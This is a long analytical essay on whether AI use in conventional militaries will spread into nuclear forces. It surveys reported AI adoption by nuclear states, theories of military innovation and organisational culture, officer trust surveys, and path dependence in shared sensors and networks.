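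The magazine warns that such forecasts could encourage "left of launch" operations, meaning attacks or sabotage against missiles before launch. Rhombus officials offer a counterexample. During a flare-up between India and Pakistan, they say, the software identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have passed for nuclear preparations but was harmless. Both the danger and the benefit are plausible, but neither shows that Rhombus's forecasts reach the officers who assess missile warnings. The contract is therefore evidence of funded AI in strategic intelligence, while its use in nuclear warning remains an allegation.

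General-purpose AI can affect nuclear judgements even when no contract covers its use in nuclear forces. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, cites the Pentagon in reporting that in the spring of 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and that American forces nearly boarded it. A defence analyst told the outlet that, according to public reports, someone had apparently used a chatbot to help write the intelligence report. If so, an error from an everyday office tool influenced a decision that could have started a crisis between two nuclear states.

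#### Planning and advice

Strategic Command is most ambitious about using AI for planning and advice. In his testimony, Cotton said that the command "will use" AI to help humans decide faster. He asked for data scientists who could work with advanced AI at several levels of secrecy, and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" to adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. He also promised that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. Most of these statements are about the future, and he described a gap still to be bridged, so the command has presumably not adopted much AI yet.

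Cotton had been more concrete in a November 2024 talk quoted by Trevithick. He wanted AI to help him give the president options for carrying out a plan in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He also wanted it to sort surveillance data and track the condition of his forces. Without AI, he said, the command might as well leave its modern headquarters for a building with "rotary phones". That remark, from the head of the nuclear forces, is close to the premise that professional norms change.

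Neuman gave a competitive reason, telling the panel that "we're going to lose" if the military does not consider AI. According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in August 2026 that rivals might use AI to improve cyberattacks and speed up targeting, which would leave commanders less time to decide. Commanders can hold both kinds of belief at once, so their speeches are a poor guide to which belief drives adoption.

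Strategic Command is also working on plans that combine nuclear and conventional forces. Cotton described a two-year test in which it worked with seven other commands on how to develop such options. If a regional command uses Maven for its conventional share of a plan, nuclear planners will receive work that AI has already shaped, even if they use no AI themselves.

#### Delivery vehicles and launch authority

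Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the submarine-launched Trident II missile, and the land-based Minuteman III navigates with sophisticated software that does not learn or adapt. By contrast, the Air Force announced plans in 2023 to fit B-52 bombers with pods that carry AI-driven sensors. AI software has also flown an experimental combat drone, the XQ-58A, in formation with an F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. Saalman thinks such pairings could eventually have a nuclear role, but these flights were tests and the drone was unarmed.

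Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, told Neuman's panel that the president will always make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Nothing on the public record contradicts this.

### The other nuclear states

China publishes principles about its nuclear forces but few details. A government white paper in November 2025 described efforts to improve early warning, command and rapid response. Saalman expects AI to help sift data from China's growing network of radars and satellites, but cites no official confirmation that it already does. There is more public evidence of research. A state missile company began work in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and combining data from several radars. The Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight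 and are hard to track.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, has published research that uses AI to study materials and simulate debris clouds. China's army uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for non-combat support, and Chinese firms sell the army AI wargaming software. None of this AI has a confirmed role in nuclear planning. Saalman suggests that two bombers and a cruise missile may include some AI, but infers this largely from what AI would be useful for.

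India says even less. The director of a state missile laboratory said in February 2025 that it uses AI to streamline the production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. Saalman also lists an AI image processor on India's Rafale jets, which can carry nuclear bombs, but one of the articles cited for this describes a November 2024 upgrade. The last of India's jets arrived two years earlier, so they may not have it. A 2022 defence ministry report covers uses of AI from logistics to autonomous weapons but never uses the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss nuclear uses of AI with Saalman, and it is unclear whether India has anything to hide.

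Saalman's survey does not cover the other six nuclear states, but a few inferences are possible. Britain's submarines carry the same Trident II missile as American ones, and no AI has been reported on that missile. France builds the Rafale and arms it with its own nuclear missile, so French nuclear-capable aircraft quite likely use AI to process images. Russia has Perimeter and Poseidon, but how far either uses learned software is not public.

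North Korea passed a law in 2022 that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify that a machine would order the strike, and officers with standing instructions could order it instead. Rhombus's work concerns what outsiders can see of North Korean and Pakistani forces, and doesn't show whether those forces use AI.

### What the lag shows

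In the table, "not surveyed" means that Saalman's study does not cover the state. The state may still have AI in its forces, and there may be public information about it. "Unknown" means that the study covers the state but gives no evidence either way.

| State | Support | Warning | Planning and advice | Delivery vehicles | Launch authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fielded | Fielded for merging sensor data; unknown for judging an attack | Planned | Planned for B-52 sensors; none reported on missiles | None reported |
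| China | Research | Research | Unknown | Alleged | None reported |
| India | Fielded in missile production | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | None reported |
| Russia | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Poseidon; use of learned software unknown | Perimeter; use of learned software unknown |
| Britain | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | None reported on Trident II | Not surveyed |
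| France | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Likely on Rafale | Not surveyed |
| Pakistan | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |
| North Korea | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Automatic strike in law; use of AI unknown |
| Israel | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not surveyed |

On this record, nuclear forces are well behind conventional forces in using AI. American staff have used AI to choose thousands of targets in a war, while Strategic Command was still describing AI for nuclear planning as a goal in 2025. But the gap may be smaller than it looks. Wars reveal which systems armies use, and companies advertise their successes in combat. Nobody has fought a war with nuclear weapons since 1945, and the software that would matter most is secret. Even if both kinds of force had adopted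 AI equally, the public would probably still see a gap. Shanahan notes that few studies try to assess AI across the whole nuclear enterprise.

Cotton's testimony is the best evidence that the American lag is real. He was addressing the senators who oversee his budget and had little reason to hide progress from them in general terms. But he was also asking for more staff, which gave him a reason to stress what was missing. Scharre and Depp's judgement supports him and is more recent, but it is about the Pentagon's priorities, and a low-priority project can still produce a working system.

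Even if the lag is real, it is weak evidence against cultural inevitability, because a cultural shift would also take time as officers with the new habits rise to senior posts. A captain who worked with Maven in Iran in 2026 is unlikely to become a general before the 2040s. Strict certification rules or a lack of interest in nuclear AI would also produce a lag. At this stage, all three explanations fit the facts about equally well.

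The kinds of equipment involved are more informative than the delay. Among American nuclear delivery vehicles, the public record shows AI only on or near aircraft that also fight conventional wars, such as the B-52 and the F-15E. It shows none on the Trident II or the Minuteman III, which have only a nuclear role. This is what one would expect if AI reached nuclear forces through shared equipment, regardless of what their officers thought of it. But engineers may instead have left AI out of the ballistic missiles because it had few uses there, whereas a bomber crew has images to sort and a long flight to plan.

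## How military organisational culture accepts or resists a new technology

The second premise is that professional norms change, so that officers come to see reliance on AI as ordinary competence. Organisational culture affects whether this happens and whether officers keep this view when they are posted to a missile base. A military body's organisational culture is its shared assumptions about its purpose, good practice and what deserves promotion.

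The Strategy Bridge's *Institutional Operating Codes* quotes a similar definition from Harold Winton, who includes in a service's culture its attitudes to its role in war, its promotion system and the other services. Mansoor and Murray, in *The Culture of Military Organizations*, quote the view that culture is more likely than explicit policy to determine what an organisation does. If so, a government's written promise of human control matters less than what its officers think a good officer does. Such claims are often circular, because people infer a culture from the behaviour they want it to explain. Researchers can avoid this by using evidence from before a service decides whether to accept a technology, such as who gets promoted, what crews practise and which mistakes end a career.

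### Four theories of military change

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen studied France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and concluded that armed forces seldom reform themselves. He argued that they change when civilian leaders, alarmed by a foreign threat, force them to. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* calls this a top-down theory. Posen's best-known case is British air defence in the late 1930s, when ministers pushed the air force to spend more on fighters, although it preferred bombers.

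On Posen's theory, AI would enter nuclear units when frightened leaders ordered it in, and the number of officers used to Maven would hardly matter. Hegseth's "AI-first" order is the kind of pressure Posen described. Horowitz (2026) also writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that governments in a hurry may clash with militaries that don't want unproven technology. But civilians can order restraint too, as the Biden administration did when it promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop. If Posen is right, the second premise could be true without explaining nuclear adoption.

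Stephen Rosen argues that a military service changes substantially only if its senior officers redefine how it will fight and create paths to promotion for the young officers who adopt the change (Small Wars Journal, 2025). American naval aviation is the standard example. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Navy's aviation bureau in the 1920s, wanted fliers to have full careers in the Navy, and a 1926 law reserved the command of aircraft carriers for officers qualified in aviation. A lieutenant could then learn to fly without fearing that he would lose his chance to command a large ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) concludes from Rosen's work that institutions change at a generational pace, however fast the technology moves.

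This condition is stricter than the second premise. Even if every officer in a missile wing thought AI was normal, Rosen would expect little to change until expertise in AI helped officers become wing commanders. Cotton's request for data scientists at Strategic Command doesn't meet the condition, because specialists who advise commanders rarely become commanders. A promotion path for AI experts inside the nuclear forces would be better evidence of a coming shift than speeches.

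Rosen also held that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime, and that the urgency and chaos of war favour smaller adaptations. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) asks whether he was wrong. The answer matters for nuclear forces because they have only exercises to learn from, while conventional forces have been learning about AI in Ukraine and Iran. If it takes combat to change minds, nuclear forces could lag behind for a very long time.

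Elizabeth Kier's theory gives culture the largest role. *Imagining war* argues that civilians set the constraints and a military's culture shapes its response to them. In 1928, for example, the French parliament cut military service to one year. French officers believed that men with so little training could not carry out an attack, so they planned for a defensive war. Another army might have trained the same recruits to attack.

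In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, the historian Douglas Porch disputes Kier's account, arguing that France and Britain lost the campaign because they carried out their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. By contrast, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Culture Does Matter* (1999) credits the German victory largely to cultural changes that the head of the German army had made in the early 1920s. Porch's objection weakens Kier's explanation of the defeat more than her explanation of how French officers chose their doctrine, and only the second matters for AI.

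Kier's theory predicts that different parts of a military will respond differently to the same order to "use AI". A targeting staff would see AI as a way to strike faster, but a missile wing would see it as an unverified part in a certified system and might comply by buying software that predicts when pumps will fail. American adoption has so far varied by use, roughly as the theory predicts.

Theo Farrell's theory gives the most support to cultural inevitability. He argued that armies copy what their profession regards as proper and modern, even where it suits them badly. In Ireland, one of his cases, rebels had fought the British with guerrilla tactics, but after independence the new state built a small conventional army along British lines that had little hope of stopping the one country likely to invade. By the same logic, nuclear officers might want AI because they see it as part of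 a serious modern force.

Whether nuclear officers would want AI depends on which profession they copy. Those who take the American air campaign in Iran as their model would want it, but those who look to other nuclear forces would find a norm of restraint, at least about launch. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz says that every nuclear state that has studied the question and published on it has rejected AI-enabled decisions over nuclear weapons, and he names the United States, Britain, France and China. Farrell's theory therefore supports the second premise only if nuclear officers identify more as military officers than as nuclear specialists.

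All four theories deal mostly with large changes that people in authority approve. In *The Future of Military Innovation Studies*, Grissom criticises the field for concentrating on senior officers and policymakers, and says it needs to study innovation that begins in field units. This gap is serious for AI because a staff officer with access to GenAI.mil can start using a chatbot to summarise reports without pressure from a worried minister or a new promotion path.

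### Checklists, pairs and inspections

The culture of American nuclear units differs a good deal from that of the targeting staffs who use Maven. Two officers in an underground launch centre spend a 24-hour shift working through checklists, which cover routine maintenance as well as launch. Under the two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Inspectors test whether the unit follows its own rules, and a failed inspection can end a commander's career.

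One error with nuclear weapons can badly damage careers. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. For about 36 hours, nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. The Air Force removed several commanders. In 2008, after investigators learned that the service had also mistakenly shipped fuses for nuclear missiles to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian head and its top general.

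AI fits this culture better in jobs where people can check its output. The two-person rule works because the second person can compare each step with a written procedure. If a neural network gives an 83% chance that a radar track is a missile, the second person can confirm that the operator entered the right query, but has no procedure for checking the number. When a tool flags a possible crack in a photograph of a bomber's skin, a mechanic can inspect the aircraft.

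*How Culture Will Impact the AI Race*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI favours organisations that reward initiative, because people must be willing to spot what the algorithm missed and act without waiting for permission. It contrasts an American culture that trusts junior officers with a Chinese one in which deviating from the plan can ruin a career, though it admits that these are broad generalisations. American missile crews, however, resemble its description of Chinese forces more than its description of American ones. If the argument is right, these crews will be slow to adopt AI and poor at using it.

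Nuclear crews who follow checklists strictly will keep out an uncertified AI tool but, more worryingly, may be bad at doubting it once it is certified. If "consult the assessment system" becomes a checklist step, they will follow it as faithfully as any other, and an officer who disregards the system's answer will risk her career.

### Sagan's case against trusting the safety record

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives reasons to be less impressed by this caution, which people who doubt that AI will spread to nuclear forces often cite. Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the records of American nuclear forces in the Cold War. Under the first theory, an organisation with strict discipline, backup systems and a habit of learning from mistakes can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the second, argued that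 serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to intervene. Sagan expected the records to support the first theory, but he found a string of near-accidents that fitted the second much better.

One false alarm occurred on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such a launch was running on their equipment when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. No checklist covered the two happening together.

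Another case shows how a safeguard can add to the danger. In the 1960s the Air Force kept an armed B-52 in the air near Thule, Greenland, to watch over the missile-warning radar there. If the base went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had gone off, the signals reaching headquarters would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Anyone who proposes a learned model as an extra check on missile warnings is proposing a similar backup, and should have to show that it cannot fail in a way that looks like an attack.

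Sagan also argued that such organisations learn little from close calls. People who report an error risk punishment, so they play it down or keep quiet, and secrecy stops outsiders from checking. Leaders then take the absence of a disaster as proof that the rules work.

A cheating scandal in 2014 followed this pattern. The Air Force found that more than 90 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nearly half of the base's missile crews, had cheated on monthly proficiency tests or known about it and said nothing. The pass mark was 90%, and most could have passed honestly. Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force secretary, concluded that they had cheated to score 100%, because commanders used the scores to decide on promotions. For years the high marks had made the force look excellent. Investigators discovered the cheating only because they were looking into drug use.

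Sagan's critics reasonably answer that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than 80 years, and that near misses may show that the safeguards work. His evidence also comes mostly from the early Cold War, when forces were larger and kept armed bombers in the air. The Air Force has since shown some ability to learn. It stopped giving percentage scores on the tests after the scandal at Malmstrom, though only once outsiders had found the problem by chance.

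Sagan's argument weakens the claim that a careful culture will keep AI out, because units that hide faults may also fail to report that a learned system has gradually become part of their work. It also weakens any later assurance that the AI is working well, since a crew that expects punishment for trouble has a motive not to report the system's mistakes. Horowitz, who is fairly relaxed about these dangers, concedes in the interview that an argument like Sagan's is a reason he might be wrong. Many small uses of AI, each pretty good and hard to track, could interact to raise the risk in ways that nobody can measure.

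### Officers who change posts

If norms spread from conventional to nuclear forces, they do so mostly through people who serve in both. US Navy submarine officers move between attack submarines, which carry no long-range nuclear missiles, and the ballistic-missile submarines that do. B-52 crews train for both conventional and nuclear missions. Strategic Command draws its staff from all the services, usually for a few years at a time. Missile officers are more isolated, since many begin their careers in the launch centres. If habits spread through postings, AI should therefore reach the planners at Strategic Command well before it reaches missile crews.

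It is harder to tell whether officers who change jobs keep the norms of the old job or adopt those of the new one. Robin Rand had been a fighter pilot before he took over Air Force Global Strike Command. Horowitz recalls that in 2016 Rand said of the new B-21 bomber, "I like the man in the loop", particularly because the aircraft would also have a nuclear mission. Shanahan similarly rejected automated launch. Two generals of that generation are weak evidence, but in each case the post or the weapon seems to have mattered more than the officer's background.

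Drones offer a better-documented parallel. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when their own troops were under fire. Horowitz notes that this held even when the drone had identical capabilities, although drone operators disputed the findings. The soldiers' trust depended on the stakes of the task. An officer could likewise consistently treat AI as routine in an intelligence cell but refuse to rely on it in a warning centre.

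People can also carry norms from nuclear to conventional forces. A submariner who joins a conventional targeting staff after three years on a missile boat may still prefer written procedures and second checks. A clean test of whether norms carry over would compare officers in the same nuclear post who had worked with AI before with those who had not. Surveys of officers in general don't make this comparison, but they do show what attitudes toward AI officers could bring to a new post.

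### What officers told Paul Lushenko

Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, ran two survey experiments in October 2023. His participants were students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, mostly experienced officers of middle rank and above, from whom the services will choose future generals and admirals. In these studies, trust meant the belief that a technology would reliably perform as expected.

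The first experiment in Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had five groups. Four read about an AI system that either helped with battlefield tactics or shaped strategy, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a scenario that specified neither the system's use nor its oversight. Everyone then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five. Trust was lowest when a machine oversaw the strategic system, at 18.8% below the fifth group's level, compared with 10.5% below when a human oversaw it. Support for the strategic system under machine oversight was 18.3% below the fifth group's level.

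Surprisingly, officers supported tactics under machine control, where software directs the people doing the fighting, more than the other three arrangements. Their support was within about 6.5% of the comparison group's. They also supported this arrangement significantly more than they trusted it, which Lushenko calls a trust paradox. An earlier survey of the American public, which he helped run, found the same pattern. According to PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI*, people who supported AI they distrusted feared missing out, expected later versions to be better, or thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

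Lushenko offers a more cultural explanation for officers' attitudes. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with the philosophers Rob Sparrow and Adam Henschke, he says that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders keep telling them that AI will decide future wars. This is very close to the second premise. If he is right, the norm could spread without anyone being convinced that the technology works. But the survey measured attitudes only once and did not vary what the leaders said, so it cannot show that their message caused this support. Civilians showed the same pattern, which suggests that military culture may not be needed to explain it.

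Lushenko asks whether officers might support handing nuclear command to battlefield AI without trusting it, and admits that the idea may seem outlandish. His figures give more support to the guess that they would not support it, because a decision to use nuclear weapons is highly strategic and these officers trusted and supported machine control of strategy least.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes the second experiment. Nearly 100 officers each read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. Nine features varied at random across the scenarios, including the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. This design shows how much each feature changes trust on average while the others vary. Lushenko converted the five-point trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 equals one point on the original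 scale.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest civilian deaths to most | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Moderate precision to maximum | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Some human control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Medium contribution to the mission to high | +0.05 | +0.20 |
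| A partner country also has it, to China or Russia also has it | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These officers leaned towards trusting AI. Their average trust was around 0.65 for many versions of the technology and 0.59 for fully autonomous systems, both above the neutral point of 0.5. Only the highest level of civilian deaths pushed the average below neutral, to 0.47. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that it was a big part of the future.

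The resulting norm permits the use of AI if it is precise, a person keeps some control and someone outside checks it. Nuclear officers could accept this norm without changing their culture much, since surety rules already require reliability and control. Maintenance software could meet these conditions. It would be hard to show that a model that judges missile attacks is precise enough, because nobody can measure its precision against real attacks. Neither experiment mentioned nuclear weapons, which the Modern War Institute lists among the subjects for later research, so applying these results to nuclear forces is an inference.

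The row about China and Russia is relevant to the rival explanation, that competition drives adoption. Telling officers that an adversary had the technology did not make them trust it more. In the first survey, officers who feared that America would fall behind reported more trust, but enthusiasm for AI could produce both the fear and the trust. Competition might still lead officers to support AI without trusting it, or lead politicians to order its use whether or not officers trust it.

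Younger people may demand less of AI. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the second survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed a great deal to the mission. Some of these cadets could be colonels by the mid-2040s, so the kind of cultural shift the second premise describes may already have begun.

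Cadets have never been responsible for a unit, and they may grow more cautious about AI once they are. Lushenko cites research in which people's high initial trust in AI declines as they see it make mistakes. His study with Sparrow, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. In the podcast, Sparrow adds that a generation that grows up with a technology may have learned from experience that the old fears were silly, or the fears may have been right and people have stopped noticing. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a survey of attitudes, because people would report high trust in both.

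These answers also date from 2023, before GenAI.mil and before American staff used Maven with a large language model to fight a war. Officers who took part in that war may trust AI more than their predecessors did, or they may trust it less after the school strike in Minab.

### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, has proposed a model of how attitudes to a technology can rise and fall. The model compares how well a technology works with how well its users think it works. Automation bias is most dangerous in the first stage, when users overestimate the technology. If an officer treats a system that is right 80% of the time as if it were right 95% of the time, it will make four times as many mistakes as the officer expects.

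Accidents and disappointments then lead to the second stage, the trust gap. The technology keeps improving, but its users are now wary and underestimate it. In the third stage, calibration, users have enough experience to judge the technology's performance fairly accurately.

Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the Union Army in the American Civil War. Breech-loading rifles, and repeating rifles that fired several shots without reloading, were mature technology when the war began. But leading Union generals preferred the familiar muzzle-loader, which required soldiers to ram each round down the barrel. Horowitz cites research finding that the delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the army's performance. Distrust was not the only obstacle, since the head of the army's ordnance department also worried about supplying many kinds of ammunition and about soldiers wasting it. Within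 a few years of the war's end, the army had made a breech-loader its standard rifle.

The army's culture doesn't easily explain both decisions, because it can't have changed completely in so short a time, but the officers' experience of the weapon had changed. A historian writing in 1862 could have said that a conservative army would never accept such rifles, and one writing in 1870 could have said that the army had been bound to accept them. Each would have mistaken one stage for a permanent trait. Someone who says today that nuclear officers are too cautious for AI, or that officers who began their careers using Maven are sure to want it, may be making the same mistake.

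Horowitz acknowledges that the model is a sketch, and real technologies do not always follow it. DVD players improved steadily and never went through hype and disappointment. Early accidents can also turn an organisation against a technology for a long time, as happened in the "AI winters", when funding dried up after AI failed to meet high expectations. People in one organisation may also be at different stages. In research with Lauren Kahn, Horowitz found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to avoid it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more made better judgements about it. Giving everyone in a nuclear command a one-day course in AI might therefore lead more of them to trust it too much.

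A force can also be at different stages with different uses of AI. Maintenance crews find out within weeks whether a part failed when the software predicted it would, so they should reach calibration fairly quickly. Target analysts can compare the software's answers with photographs taken after a strike. Early-warning officers have no real attacks to learn from, and if Sagan is right, they will not hear about some of their software's false alarms either.

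This makes the transfer of norms risky. An analyst may have correctly learned, over several years, to rely on AI for identifying vehicles in satellite images. If she moves to a warning centre and trusts its software just as much, her earlier experience doesn't justify that confidence. She would be back in the first stage and would have no way of noticing. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap might be useful in this job as a hedge against automation bias. The drawback is that some warning officers would then be too suspicious of a system that works.

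## Path dependence: how adoption in one force could commit another

Nuclear officers could stay wary of AI and still come to depend on it if the forces around them buy equipment and train people in ways that leave no affordable alternative. This is the less cultural half of the third premise, transfer to nuclear forces. It rests on path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives steadily more costly.

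### How early choices become hard to leave

More than half of the world's railway routes use track 4 feet 8½ inches wide. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this to the engineer George Stephenson, who had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Engineers have usually preferred wider track, but railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so anything new has to fit what is already in use. New lines also copied their neighbours' width so that trains could run from one line to the next.

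The economic historian Paul David named three conditions for path dependence: the parts of a system must fit together, a technique must become more valuable as more people use it, and the investment must be hard to reverse. In *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, David (1994) extended the argument to organisations, where people learn from experience what to expect of one another and can then coordinate without central direction. For example, everyone at a headquarters might come to expect the morning's intelligence in one program's format.

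The economist Brian Arthur modeled path dependence mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, adopters choose in turn between two technologies, A and B, and half naturally prefer each. In a numerical version that Puffert gives, an adopter gets 10 points from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus one point for every ten earlier adopters of the chosen technology. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even adopters who naturally prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. The adopters arrive in random order, so nobody can predict which technology will win, but one is certain to win eventually, after about 440 adoptions on average.

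Arthur identified four sources of these increasing returns, which Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies to government. In military AI they would work roughly like this:

- Set-up costs: once the Pentagon has paid for secure data centres and engineers with security clearances, adding another user costs little.
- Learning: staff get better at using a system, and its makers improve it as they see where it fails.
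- Coordination: a planning tool is worth more to one headquarters if the headquarters it works with use the same tool.
- Expectations: officers and contractors back the technology they expect to win, which helps it win. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that even rational expectations can make it harder to leave a path.

A path is locked in once leaving it would take more money and effort than any available alternative is worth. Some economists use "lock-in" more narrowly, as in a FindLaw encyclopedia entry that limits it to cases where people are stuck with something inferior even though they know of a better option and could switch without great cost.

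Path dependence gives only weak support to a claim of inevitability. In Arthur's model, some technology is certain to win, but small early events determine which one. The theory could equally explain why nuclear forces never adopt AI, because surety rules, certified software and crews trained on checklists also reflect decades of investment and benefit from the same four sources of increasing returns. AI adoption in conventional forces can commit nuclear forces to AI only if something connects the two paths.

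Nuclear power is a case where military use of a technology led a civilian industry to commit to it. Most civilian reactors use a "light-water" design that engineers adapted from submarines. Robin Cowan, whose work Puffert summarises, argued that the United States rushed this design into civilian use during the Cold War to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Experience with the design then made it the rational choice for new reactors, although other designs might have proved better with as much development. Unlike nuclear forces, however, the civilian industry was new and had no established design to give up.

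Nuclear forces have less to give up by adopting AI when they are replacing their equipment anyway. Lieutenant General Gebara (2026) told Congress that the Air Force is renewing everything from delivery vehicles to command and control. Admiral Correll of Strategic Command called this a "once-in-every-other-generation" effort that includes integrating AI, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. If path dependence matters here, design choices made in the next few years will affect the role of AI in nuclear forces more than the opinions of generals in the 2040s will.

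### Do people fix mistakes they can see?

Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of these ideas, accept in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that early choices have lasting effects. They argue that these effects are often harmless, and sometimes harmful in ways nobody could have foreseen. They count path dependence as a failure only when people could have recognised and reached a better outcome at an acceptable cost but didn't. They think such failures are rare because someone can usually profit by correcting them.

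In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast. After 90 adoptions, A would be worth 19 points and B 31. Adopters who look only at their own payoff will all choose A, so B will never be adopted. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

The evidence from markets is mixed. David's most famous case was the QWERTY keyboard, which he thought had locked out the faster Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. An ergonomics expert whom Puffert consulted puts it at about 10%, but even this may not repay the cost of retraining. Britain's small coal wagons are stronger evidence of lock-in. By one historian's estimate, replacing them with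 larger ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, but they survived until the government nationalised the railways and mines after the Second World War. The mines owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of them had been replaced.

A defence department can coordinate a change in a way the railways could not, because one secretary can give orders to both the conventional and the nuclear forces. But the Congressional Research Service describes NC3 as spread across services, commands and other Pentagon bodies, and Hays thinks that too many organisations share responsibility for it. Pierson argues that politics is generally worse than markets at correcting such errors, because competition is weaker, politicians have shorter time horizons, and institutions favour the status quo. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), who criticise path-dependence arguments,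 do not rule this out, since they limit their finding to private markets and add that less is known about other settings.

A bigger problem with their objection is that it depends on someone noticing the loss. The railways could work out what small wagons cost them each year. If maintenance software keeps sending technicians to replace healthy parts, they will complain and the Air Force can drop the software. But a learned model that would misread a rare kind of missile warning might cause no visible loss for decades, and officials could keep using it without ignoring anything they knew. So the objection is fairly reassuring about support work but much less so about warning.

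### Shared sensors and networks

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain that the CJADC2 strategy has three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second, in which software organises and analyses incoming data for commanders. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the Pentagon wants this integration only where "appropriate", a condition that leaves considerable discretion to whoever applies it.

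Gebara told the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies that when he was a lieutenant, NC3 was completely apart from conventional command and control, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He now thinks NC3 modernisation can benefit from work on the joint network. An earlier report in the magazine describes Strategic Command's plan to replace hardwired links between fixed points with a network based on internet protocols. Adding a data source to a hardwired system requires justifying and installing a new connection, whereas on a network a change in permissions may be enough.

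Even so, the forces won't merge by themselves. Engineers have to build the links, and officials can refuse to approve them. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted by The Watch (2026) says that many advanced weapons were not designed to connect in this way, and that most defence systems use about a dozen different software languages.

The natural place to cut this channel is the gateway where outside data enter a warning or command centre. The Arms Control Association recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person must carry results from one to the other. Hays describes a Cold War precedent in which NORAD assessed possible attacks and a different organisation, Strategic Air Command, would have carried out the response. A human link would stop a software error from passing directly to the launch system, but it would not keep AI out of warning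 unless the gateway also rejected data that AI had already processed.

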